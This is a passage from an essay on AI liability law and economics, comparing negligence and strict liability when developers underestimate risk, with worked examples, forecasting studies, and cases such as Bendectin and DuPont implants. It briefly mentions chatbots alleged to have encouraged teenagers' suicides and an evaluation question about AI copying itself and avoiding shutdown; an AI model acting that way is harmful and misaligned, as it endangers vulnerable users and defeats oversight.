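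In the example, a direct switch from negligence to double damages fails. Both rules lead to the same level of care, so under any shared belief, one side's gain is the other's loss. Franzoni instead switches in two steps. The first, from negligence to strict liability with ordinary damages, passes because if the developer were right about the risk, $32.2 million would be too much to spend on care, and the two sides could share the saving. The second, increasing the damages, passes because someone could believe that harm is certain at the lower level of care and rare at the higher one. But neither side believes this, and it contradicts the belief that justified the first step. Franzoni acknowledges that even this reasoning can fail if damages far exceed the harm.

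A regulator that cares about accidents and the cost of preventing them has little reason to count the $20 million. It might still prefer double damages because, unlike negligence, they keep the $50 million system off the market. But it would have to know *b* to set them, while a standard of $32.2 million leads any developer with *b* above 0.37 to take the right care.

### When the standard is uncertain

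No court will announce a figure like $32.2 million in advance. Richard Craswell and John Calfee examined the effects of this uncertainty in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). When an injurer doesn't know exactly how much care a court will require, taking more care gradually raises its chance of escaping liability. A little uncertainty tends to produce too much care, because spending slightly more improves that chance a great deal. But if the standard is very uncertain, injurers can take too little care, because they may escape liability even when careless.

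The next table also accounts for optimism. It shows how many millions of dollars a developer spends if it considers every standard within a range equally likely.

| Possible standards | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| 22.2 to 42.2 | 36.9 | 28.7 | 13.9 |
| 0 to 64.4 | 29.1 | 18.7 | 15.3 |

The first column follows Craswell and Calfee's pattern, but the optimists take less care under either kind of uncertainty than they would under a known standard. In the middle row, the developer with a *b* of 0.4 stops trying to meet the standard. In the last row, the developer with a *b* of 0.5 spends almost exactly what it would under strict liability. Negligence does better with optimists largely because they know what they have to do to avoid liability, which they can't know when the standard is vague.

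### Hindsight and the division of blame

Courts also judge the risk after the harm has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should take a precaution against a flood that had not yet happened, and 24 per cent said it should. A second group saw parallel evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A procedure designed to reduce the effect of hindsight made no significant difference.

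The experiment involved a hypothetical flood, so it can't show how large the effect would be after an AI accident. But if hindsight doubles a court's estimate of the risk, the standard rises to $46.1 million. A developer that agrees with the regulator will meet it, spending $13.9 million too much. If the developer with a *b* of 0.5 foresees the higher standard, it will expect ignoring it to cost $38.3 million, so it will go back to spending $18.3 million. Only developers with a *b* above about 0.74 will still comply. Under negligence, a developer's decision depends on how its estimate of the risk compares with the court's, so a court that exaggerates the danger can lead optimistic developers to take less care.

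Juries may also divide fault among several parties, which affects how much a negligent developer pays. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which 199 American mock jurors divided the blame in scenarios such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of business data. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

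In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the system (73 per cent), some of that blame moved to the victim or user instead of all going to the company that deployed the system. Some participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, blame still shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 responses (27 per cent). Some of this shifting was presumably reasonable, because the researchers had designed two of the four scenarios so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. The study concerned deployers, which are not always the developers, and it did not test hindsight.

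Still, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, divided blame shrinks the drop in expected liability that a developer gets from meeting the standard. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 that expects to bear half the fault will act like one with a *b* of 0.25, ignoring the standard and spending only $4.5 million. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect both their shares from whichever can pay. That would help when a jury blames the user, but not when it blames the victim.

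### Care that a court can't see, and harm that care wouldn't have prevented

A negligence standard can cover only precautions that a court can observe. Shavell's example of one that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In AI, another might be how hard staff think about a strange test result before deciding that it is harmless. A developer that meets the standard gains no legal protection from this kind of care. Under strict liability, it would take as much of this care as its own estimate of the risk justified.

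Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove when a system plainly malfunctions, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicide. Courts could let a jury infer negligence from the system's behaviour alone or, in a stronger version, require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Either change would make a careless developer more likely to pay. But a careful developer that couldn't prove its care might also lose, and the more likely that is, the less a developer gains by taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks.

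The plaintiff must prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped some tests, for example, the plaintiff must show that those tests would have prevented the injury. A court that could apply this requirement perfectly would remove the sudden drop in expected damages at the standard. If the developer with a *b* of 0.5 spends $18.3 million, it leaves a 4 per cent chance of harm by the regulator's estimate, but 2 per cent would have remained even with full care. Half of the possible accidents would have happened anyway, so the developer doesn't have to pay for them. Its expected damages fall from $20 million to $10 million by its own estimate, and its total cost falls to $28.3 million, which is now less than the cost of meeting the standard.

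Every developer with a *b* below 1 will likewise spend only what it would under strict liability. Real courts can rarely separate the two kinds of accident so neatly, especially when nobody fully understands how the system works. If they give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt, the drop returns, but if they give it to the developer, a careless one may pay nothing.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

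The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive includes a defence for undiscoverable defects, and the manufacturer's own belief is irrelevant there too. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the test for a similar defence in the original 1985 directive covers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the producer had it. The court's Advocate General had gone further and suggested that a single dissenting scientific opinion could defeat the defence.

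On that view, an AI developer couldn't rely on the fact that most experts had shared its optimism. But general warnings about AI might not defeat the defence, since the question is whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect. The revised directive also takes account of knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If the developer keeps updating an AI system, that could include knowledge from years after its release.

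The defence lowers the damages a developer expects to pay for obscure dangers, but it doesn't create a drop in liability like the one at the negligence standard. No level of spending on precautions guarantees that a defect will count as undiscoverable, so an optimistic developer has no spending target that would secure the defence.

### Harms too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan also argues for negligence because a developer may be unable to pay for the worst harms. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage, but the damage would be $1 trillion from one release and $5 trillion from the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything if either release caused the damage, so it has no reason to choose the safer one. Under negligence, choosing the safer release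 might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

The running example supports him up to a point. A developer that agrees with the regulator but has only $500 million will spend $18.3 million under strict liability and the full $32.2 million under negligence. But a developer that is also optimistic meets the standard only if *b* times its assets is more than about $368 million, so with a *b* of 0.5 it would need about $736 million.

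Another of Ramakrishnan's illustrations shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. It can reduce the chance to 1 per cent for $10 million, to 0.5 per cent for $50 million, or to 0.1 per cent for $200 million. The $200 million option is best for society. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two more expensive options. But even if the developer accepts these probabilities, it can choose the $10 million option and expect to lose another $50 million in damages (1 per cent of its $5 billion), for a total of $60 million. It would therefore spend $50 million to meet a court's standard of care, but not $200 million. With a *b* of 0.5, the expected total falls to $35 million, and the developer would not spend even the $50 million.

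## Why developers and regulators disagree, and what liability does about it

A developer might put the danger at a fifth of the regulator's figure because it has run tests the regulator has never seen. It might also have started from a different hunch, preferred not to look too closely, or been the most optimistic of several firms that could have built the system. The belief ratio is the same in each case, and so is its effect on precautions under strict liability, but how likely the developer is to be wrong depends on why it disagrees.

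### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

Liability has a clear advantage when the developer knows more about the risk than the regulator does. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell compares liability with safety regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He models the difference in knowledge in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all of them, which makes the safer firms take too much care and lets the more dangerous ones take too little. Under liability, each firm can match its care to its own risk.

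To see how much this is worth in the running example, suppose the regulator's 10 per cent is an average over two kinds of AI system that look identical from outside. Without precautions, half the systems have a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm and half have an 18 per cent chance. Each developer has tested its own system and knows which kind it is. As before, every $13.9 million spent on precautions halves the chance of harm. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the total cost includes the expected harm.

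| Chance of harm without precautions | Spending under strict liability | Total cost under strict liability | Total cost if everyone must spend 32.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 20.0 | 36.2 |
| 18% | 43.9 | 63.9 | 68.2 |

On average, strict liability costs $10.2 million less per system than the uniform standard. It also leads to better release decisions. If each system is worth $50 million, the developer with the 2 per cent system will rightly release it, and the developer with the 18 per cent system will rightly hold it back. A regulator going by the average would put the cost of each system at $52.2 million and want to block both.

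The developer of the 2 per cent system has a *b* of 0.2. The earlier developer with that ratio spent nothing on precautions, and the regulator put the cost at $100 million. This developer also spends nothing, but is right to do so, because no precaution would save more than it costs.

A developer that mistakenly believes it has a 2 per cent system will also spend nothing. If the chance is really 18 per cent, the expected harm is $180 million. For developers that believe they have the safer kind, the uniform standard is the better policy if more than about one in eight are wrong. So even when developers usually know more than regulators, the standard can still be better, because developers' mistakes are expensive.

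The regulator can also combine the two policies. If exactly one in eight of these developers is wrong, either policy alone costs about $40 million per system. Keeping strict liability and also requiring everyone to spend at least $14 million lowers the cost to about $34 million. More generally, Shavell finds that using both is often best, with a lower minimum standard than the regulator would choose without liability.

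Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the firms don't. In his numerical example, the harm a firm could cause is the sum of an amount between $0 and $90,000 that only the firm knows and an amount that only the regulator knows. The firms assume this second amount is $10,000. When it is really $20,000, they underestimate the average harm by about 15 per cent, and liability alone still does better than a standard alone. He finds that regulation can do better if they underestimate the harm by much more.

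Shavell suggested in 1983 that regulators may understand many health and environmental risks better than firms do, because assessing them takes medical or ecological expertise. With AI, much of the expertise is inside the firms. Ramakrishnan notes that even the independent organisations that test AI models employ many former staff of the leading developers and need the developers' permission to examine their systems. A regulator could still know more about some things, such as what attackers are planning or which accidents have happened at several developers.

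### Weil's argument, and where it holds

In a 2025 essay, Weil replied to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier argued that the technology was poorly understood and that social norms around it were still forming. Weil argued that these conditions make liability indispensable.

Detailed safety rules, he argues, impose costs before anyone has been hurt, so a society has to agree on how serious the danger is and how much to spend reducing it. Politics tends to amplify disagreements about both, and the resulting rules may be far too lax or far too strict. Requiring official approval has a similar problem, because officials must decide which risks are acceptable while experts still dispute how large they are. Under liability, by contrast, courts assign responsibility after people have been injured, and the developer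 pays according to what happened.

Weil also thinks AI companies' expertise makes them best placed to find ways of protecting third parties, such as changing a system's design, paying for more safety research or testing models more thoroughly before release. A company that only has to follow rules has little reason to do more than they require, but one that must pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has anticipated, and to keep looking after release.

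Weil is largely right that people can agree to enact the rule while disagreeing about the danger. They can still agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it, and anyone who thinks AI accidents are very unlikely should expect the rule to cost developers little. The legislature also doesn't need to ask developers what they believe, because a developer that plays down the danger in public but worries about it privately will act on its private estimate. Still, someone who doubts the danger may object to litigation costs or mistaken verdicts, and the European Parliament has divided over AI liability without first settling how dangerous AI is.

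Liability can make a developer pay for harm even if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk, provided that victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. Weil writes that liability scales with risk as injuries reveal it. This happens quickly only when injuries are common. Suppose the regulator expects a medical chatbot to injure 200 people a year and the developer expects 20. A year of claims should show which estimate is badly wrong, and the developer can correct its own.

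Rare disasters provide no such correction. If the regulator thinks a system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, it should expect an 82 per cent chance of ten years without one. A developer that puts the annual chance at 0.2 per cent should expect a 98 per cent chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely favour the developer's estimate, and the developer would have paid no damages in that time even if the regulator was right.

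Liability leads a developer to act on its own estimate of the risk, so its value as a deterrent depends on whether the developer's expertise has made that estimate better than the regulator's. With the 2 per cent and 18 per cent systems it had, and liability led the developer to use what it knew. A mistaken developer will act on its estimate in the same way. Weil's essay doesn't discuss a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger, the case Guerreiro and colleagues consider.

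### Why sharing evidence should end a disagreement

If the developer disagreed only because it had better evidence, it could show that evidence to the regulator. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, two people must agree even if they haven't shared their evidence. They must start from the same prior, meaning the estimate each would give before seeing any evidence, and revise it correctly as evidence arrives. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

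For example, suppose a developer and a regulator both think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous flaw. Each privately runs a separate test that gives the right answer nine times in ten. The developer's test finds nothing, so the developer lowers its estimate to 1.2 per cent. The regulator's test indicates a flaw, so the regulator raises its estimate to 50 per cent. When they share these estimates, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, so both return to 10 per cent without sharing their test reports.

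John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that, under similar assumptions, two people who keep announcing their revised estimates will eventually agree, though one exchange isn't always enough.

If an open and honest discussion doesn't end in agreement, either the two sides started from different priors or at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly. Different priors are plausible with AI because there is no long record of similar systems that would give everyone the same starting figure. The next table shows what happens when the developer starts with a prior of 1 per cent, the regulator starts with 10 per cent, and both see the same test results.

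| Results both have seen | Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| One clean test | 0.11% | 1.2% | 0.09 |
| One alarm | 8.3% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Two alarms | 45% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Three alarms | 88% | 99% | 0.89 |

Alarms bring developers' and regulators' estimates of risk closer together. Clean tests leave the ratio between the two estimates almost unchanged, but the disagreement matters less because both sides now expect little harm.

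Strict liability leaves the developer and the regulator with different priors. The developer acts on its own prior and pays damages if it turns out to be wrong. An accident might persuade the developer to take more care with its next system, but only after the harm has been done. Negligence relies on the court's prior instead, which helps only if that prior is better than the developer's.

### What happened when forecasters argued about AI

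A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity provides some evidence on whether discussion brings people closer to agreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022, and *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes it. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments.

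The median AI expert thought there was a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 2.1 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates barely converged.

If superforecasters developed AI and the experts regulated it, *b* would be about 0.18 for the lesser catastrophe, which is below the 0.2 at which a developer in the running example stops taking precautions.

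In 2023, a smaller study focused on AI recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to spend eight weeks looking for the causes of their disagreement (Rosenberg et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. These estimates give a *b* of 0.006, but the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

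The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They also found some evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other. Some of the dispute was about timing, since the groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent.

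In September 2025 the institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought the future would be. Someone who is right about the pace of progress may also still be wrong about the harm it causes.

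The participants weren't AI companies or government agencies, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the typical *b* between a real developer and regulator. But most of the superforecasters had no AI product to sell, so large disagreements can evidently persist among people with little financial reason to be optimistic. Making developers pay for harm would therefore not be enough to remove such disagreements.

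### Paying to find out

A developer can also do research to learn more about a risk. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability gives an injurer the right incentive to do this, because the injurer pays both for the research and for any harm it would have prevented. Under negligence, whether the incentive is right depends on the details of the rule.

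Suppose a $15 million test would reveal whether an AI system has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm, and the developer could then fix the flaw cheaply. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the flaw exists, the test is worth $100 million to it. If it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, the test is worth only $10 million and it won't pay for it. If the regulator correctly puts the chance at 10 per cent, a developer that underestimates the risk in this way will decline the test even though it needs it most.

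Shavell's result doesn't cover a developer that is wrong about the odds that its activity is dangerous. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version of the model, an injurer doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous, but it does know the correct odds. A developer with the wrong odds will also misjudge what it would gain by checking them.

A negligence rule may not help either. Even if a court would treat skipping the test as careless, the developer that puts the risk at 1 per cent still expects the $15 million test to save it only $10 million in damages. The rule would change its decision if it also saw a 1 per cent chance of a different $1 billion accident that no test could prevent, and a court would excuse it from paying for that accident if it had run the test. Skipping the test would then expose it to $20 million in expected damages, so it would buy the test. But this extra incentive disappears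 if the court holds careless developers liable only for accidents that the test would have prevented.

A cheaper preliminary test can lead some optimistic developers to run the full test. If a $1 million preliminary test gives the right answer nine times in ten, an alarm would raise a developer's estimate from 1 per cent to 8.3 per cent, which would make the full test worth $83 million. The preliminary test is therefore worth about $7 million to the developer, so it will buy it. A developer that started at 0.1 per cent would raise its estimate only to 0.9 per cent after an alarm. It still wouldn't buy the full test, so it has no reason to run the preliminary one.

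### Reasons not to look

Even a developer that estimates the risk correctly may prefer not to investigate it. Ramakrishnan argues that test results may help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm, and may show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. The same problem arises with chemicals and other dangerous products, but he finds it especially troubling with AI because the public relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

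Suppose a free study would let a developer halve a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The victims would have a 20 per cent chance of proving what caused their losses without the study, and an 80 per cent chance with it in evidence. The developer therefore expects to pay $20 million if it doesn't do the study and $40 million if it does. It will turn the study down, even though the study would prevent $50 million of expected harm and the developer agrees exactly with the regulator about the danger.

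Wendy Wagner described this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A person who sues a chemical company usually has to prove that its product can cause the disease, and the company may be the only one that could have done the research. If it never did, the lawsuit may fail.

Strict liability doesn't necessarily solve this, because a plaintiff still has to show that the developer's system caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy of the model. If an attacker uses a published copy, the victims may never be able to show which model it was, whereas a developer that provides access through its own servers can keep records. The developer therefore expects to pay less if it publishes the weights, which gives it a reason to choose the more dangerous kind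 of release. Under negligence, a court might at least count that choice against the developer.

Testing can also help a developer in court. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had thoroughly tested its GPT-4o model, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers took a similar view. This is probably right for a developer that finds little or fixes what it finds, but the records are more dangerous to one that discovers a problem it can't fix and releases the system anyway.

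Courts could also increase the damages a developer expects to pay if it skips safety research. Wagner proposed that courts presume a product caused the harm if its manufacturer had failed to do basic safety research, and leave the manufacturer to prove otherwise. In the example of the free study, suppose this presumption raises the victims' chance of winning to 80 per cent if the developer hasn't done the study. The developer then expects to pay $80 million if it skips the study and $40 million if it doesn't, so it will do the study.

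The presumption works at any value of *b* if the study is free. If the study costs $15 million, a developer with a *b* below about 0.38 will refuse to run it, because it expects the study to save it less than $15 million. Wagner's rule removes the legal advantage of not knowing, but a developer that expects a study to find nothing still won't pay much for it.

Ramakrishnan considers several penalties that a legislature might add. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it hadn't tried to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had never hired such evaluators. The legislature could also penalise a developer for leaving out a safeguard that a comparable developer was using. This last penalty has an advantage when beliefs about risk differ, because it uses a competitor's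 judgment about which safeguards are worth having.

Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough. Developers would pay them only after an accident and a successful lawsuit, so a developer that thinks an accident is unlikely discounts them too. If skipping the $15 million test doubled the damages, a developer that put the risk at 1 per cent would run the test, but one that put it at 0.5 per cent would not. When a regulator orders the test, the developer has to run it whatever it expects to find.

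### Believing what is comfortable

A developer may avoid a study deliberately, for legal reasons, or because it has persuaded itself that there is nothing to study. George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled the second kind of behaviour in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). In their model, workers in a dangerous job find fear unpleasant, so some come to believe that the job is safe. When new safety equipment that is well worth its price later becomes available, these workers don't buy it. Akerlof and Dickens show that a law requiring the equipment can make even these workers better off.

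Roland Bénabou extended the idea to organisations in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, people working on a joint project can accept bad news or ignore it. If colleagues who ignore the news make a disaster more likely, the truth becomes more painful for everyone else, which gives them more reason to ignore it too. Beliefs also spread down a hierarchy, since employees whose prospects depend on a deluded boss have more to fear from the truth. This seems plausible at an AI company whose staff hold valuable shares, though the paper is theoretical and isn't about AI.

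An experiment using a real lawsuit suggests how easily people's interests affect their estimates. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file from a road accident case in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when participants knew their roles before reading the file, but about $6,900 higher when they learned their roles afterwards. A developer may be similarly optimistic about its chance of losing a lawsuit (*q*) and the size of the award (*D*), as well as about the danger itself.

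Larger damages could make this problem better or worse. They give a developer more reason to face the facts, because a comforting mistake about the risk could lose it more money, but they also make the facts more frightening. Suppose a legislature doubles the damages for a developer with a *b* of 0.5. If the developer's estimate stays the same, its spending rises from $18.3 million to the right amount, $32.2 million. But if the larger damages lead it to underestimate the risk even more, and *b* falls to 0.25, the two changes cancel and it still spends $18.3 million. Neither Akerlof and Dickens nor Bénabou measured which effect is stronger.

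Self-deception can also have a legal benefit. American courts often reserve punitive damages for defendants that consciously disregarded a known danger, so a developer that has sincerely persuaded itself not to worry may have a better defence against them than one whose managers wrote down their doubts. That sincerity does not protect the developer against a claim of ordinary negligence.

Regulation can have the same problem, because someone has to recognise a danger before regulators can require a safeguard against it. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while people followed the formal procedures.

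### The most optimistic developer goes first

Developers and regulators can also disagree when developers as a group are neither biased nor badly informed. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take an action on behalf of everyone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act. That person's error tends to grow with the number of people who could act.

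Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the power of five, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases the system. To bring this down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent.

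Real developers use similar methods and read the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If half of each developer's 10 per cent came from a mistake that all five would make together, the chance of a release would be about 28 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if their errors were independent. But no competitor would notice the shared mistake, because all five would have made it.

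The same applies to the belief ratio. If each of five developers is equally likely to have a *b* of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, they agree with the regulator on average, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one has a *b* of 0.5. Under strict liability, that developer will release the $50 million system and leave the public $8.3 million worse off.

This changes the case for higher damages. Doubling the damages can make any one developer too cautious, but when five developers could release much the same system, the public may need only one of them to release it. Double damages would keep the $50 million system off the market whatever the five developers believed. A $90 million system would still reach the public, and a developer with a *b* of 0.5 would take the right care with it. In the 13 per cent of cases where no developer is that optimistic, one of them would still release it but would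 spend too much on precautions. The regulator would need to know roughly how much the developers' estimates vary, but not what each developer believes.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, allow for the most optimistic person's tendency to act first, or defer to the group. A developer that notices four capable competitors holding back a similar system should ask why. Strict liability gives it some reason to ask, because it will have to pay if the system causes the harm they feared. But the competitors may have held back for commercial reasons, and if they did find a danger, their lawyers may have advised them not to write it down.

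## What firms did when they were sure their products were safe

Lawsuits have led firms to redesign, restrict or stop selling products they trusted. In theory, a developer that thinks harm is very unlikely will hardly react to the prospect of paying for it, but these firms expected to be sued. Other people carried on even though they stood to lose their savings, their companies or even their lives if they were wrong, and most of them expected nothing to go wrong.

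### A drug withdrawn without good evidence of harm

American doctors began prescribing Bendectin for nausea in pregnancy in the 1950s. By the late 1970s, parents were suing its maker, later called Merrell Dow, because they believed it had caused their children's birth defects. The company insisted the drug was safe. In May 1983 a jury in Washington, DC awarded one plaintiff $750,000, and about two weeks later Merrell Dow stopped making Bendectin, blaming the cost of litigation and insurance.

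Merrell Dow won almost all the litigation, and the courts eventually threw out the $750,000 award. In 1984 the company offered $120 million to settle all the claims, but an appeals court blocked the settlement. The next year a jury decided more than 1,000 claims at once in the company's favour. One of the remaining cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, reached the Supreme Court in 1993. By then the company's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused birth defects.

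In *Bendectin and Birth Defects* (2003), Kutcher and colleagues, one of whom had given evidence for the company, looked at what happened after the drug's withdrawal. The rates of the birth defects they examined did not fall when women stopped taking it, but the rate of hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy doubled. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Diclegis, which has the same two active ingredients as the last version of Bendectin.

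Liability changed the company's conduct even though it believed the chance of harm was near zero, and later evidence suggests the company was right. American women had no approved version of the drug for 30 years.

Merrell Dow would have faced claims over Bendectin even if everyone had known the drug's true risk. About 3 per cent of babies have a major birth defect, and roughly 30 million women are thought to have used Bendectin during pregnancy. Even if the drug caused no defects, about 900,000 of those women would have had a baby with one. Many of those parents would wonder whether the drug was to blame, and a few would sue.

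### The suppliers who left the implant market

Something similar happened to companies that only supplied materials. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States, using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money.

Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants in total.

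DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant, including those nobody had complained about. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits.

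Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new devices by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Their sample contained 46,645 patents from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the results concern devices such as heart valves and artificial hips. After 1990, implant patents were 36 per cent lower than they would have been if the earlier gap between implants and other devices had stayed the same. The fall began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left.

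Implant makers more likely cut back because they lost access to materials than because they feared lawsuits themselves or because patients no longer trusted implants. Patenting by American firms fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

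The study doesn't show that the public ended up worse off. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't account for injuries the devices might have caused. DuPont's confidence was also narrower than Merrell Dow's. DuPont denied that it was at fault for the jaw implant failures, but the implants did fail, and it had told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment about its materials.

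DuPont could easily give up the implant market because it earned almost nothing there. A developer whose AI model serves thousands of businesses might likewise cut off a few small medical start-ups and keep its other customers. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen, since harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on a large supplier's product would go bankrupt if they had to pay damages.

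### Expecting lawsuits without expecting harm

A developer's expected liability costs depend partly on how likely it thinks its system is to cause harm. But a person can sue without proof that the product caused the damage, and even a successful defence costs money. A firm can therefore expect large bills while believing that it has hurt nobody.

Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot suffer a certain kind of injury each year. The regulator thinks the chatbot caused 100 of these injuries and the developer thinks it caused 10, so *b* is 0.1. If the developer had to pay $1 million for each injury it thought it had caused, a safeguard that prevented half of them would save it $5 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard for $20 million.

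Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 users sue each year, and each suit costs $1 million to fight or settle. The developer expects to pay $50 million a year, whoever is right about the cause. If the safeguard would prevent half the suits, it would save $25 million a year, so the developer buys it.

A very confident developer may overestimate how many of these cases it will win. But it gets a legal bill every month and can read other companies' verdicts, so it should discover that mistake soon, whereas a mistake about a rare danger would take longer to discover.

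This kind of pressure also pushes the developer to reduce lawsuits, which may not reduce injuries. The developer would pay as much for a warning label that deterred half the plaintiffs from suing but protected no one as for a safety measure that halved lawsuits by preventing injuries. Merrell Dow and DuPont ended their exposure to new claims by stopping sales, and patients bore much of the resulting harm.

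### Chatbots and teenagers

AI companies have responded to the same kind of pressure in recent suits over chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI. Both companies soon changed their products, but much else was happening at the time that could also have prompted the changes.

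| Date | What the company changed | What else was pressing on it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline and tightened its settings for minors | Garcia's suit and heavy press coverage |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families and an investigation by the state's attorney general |
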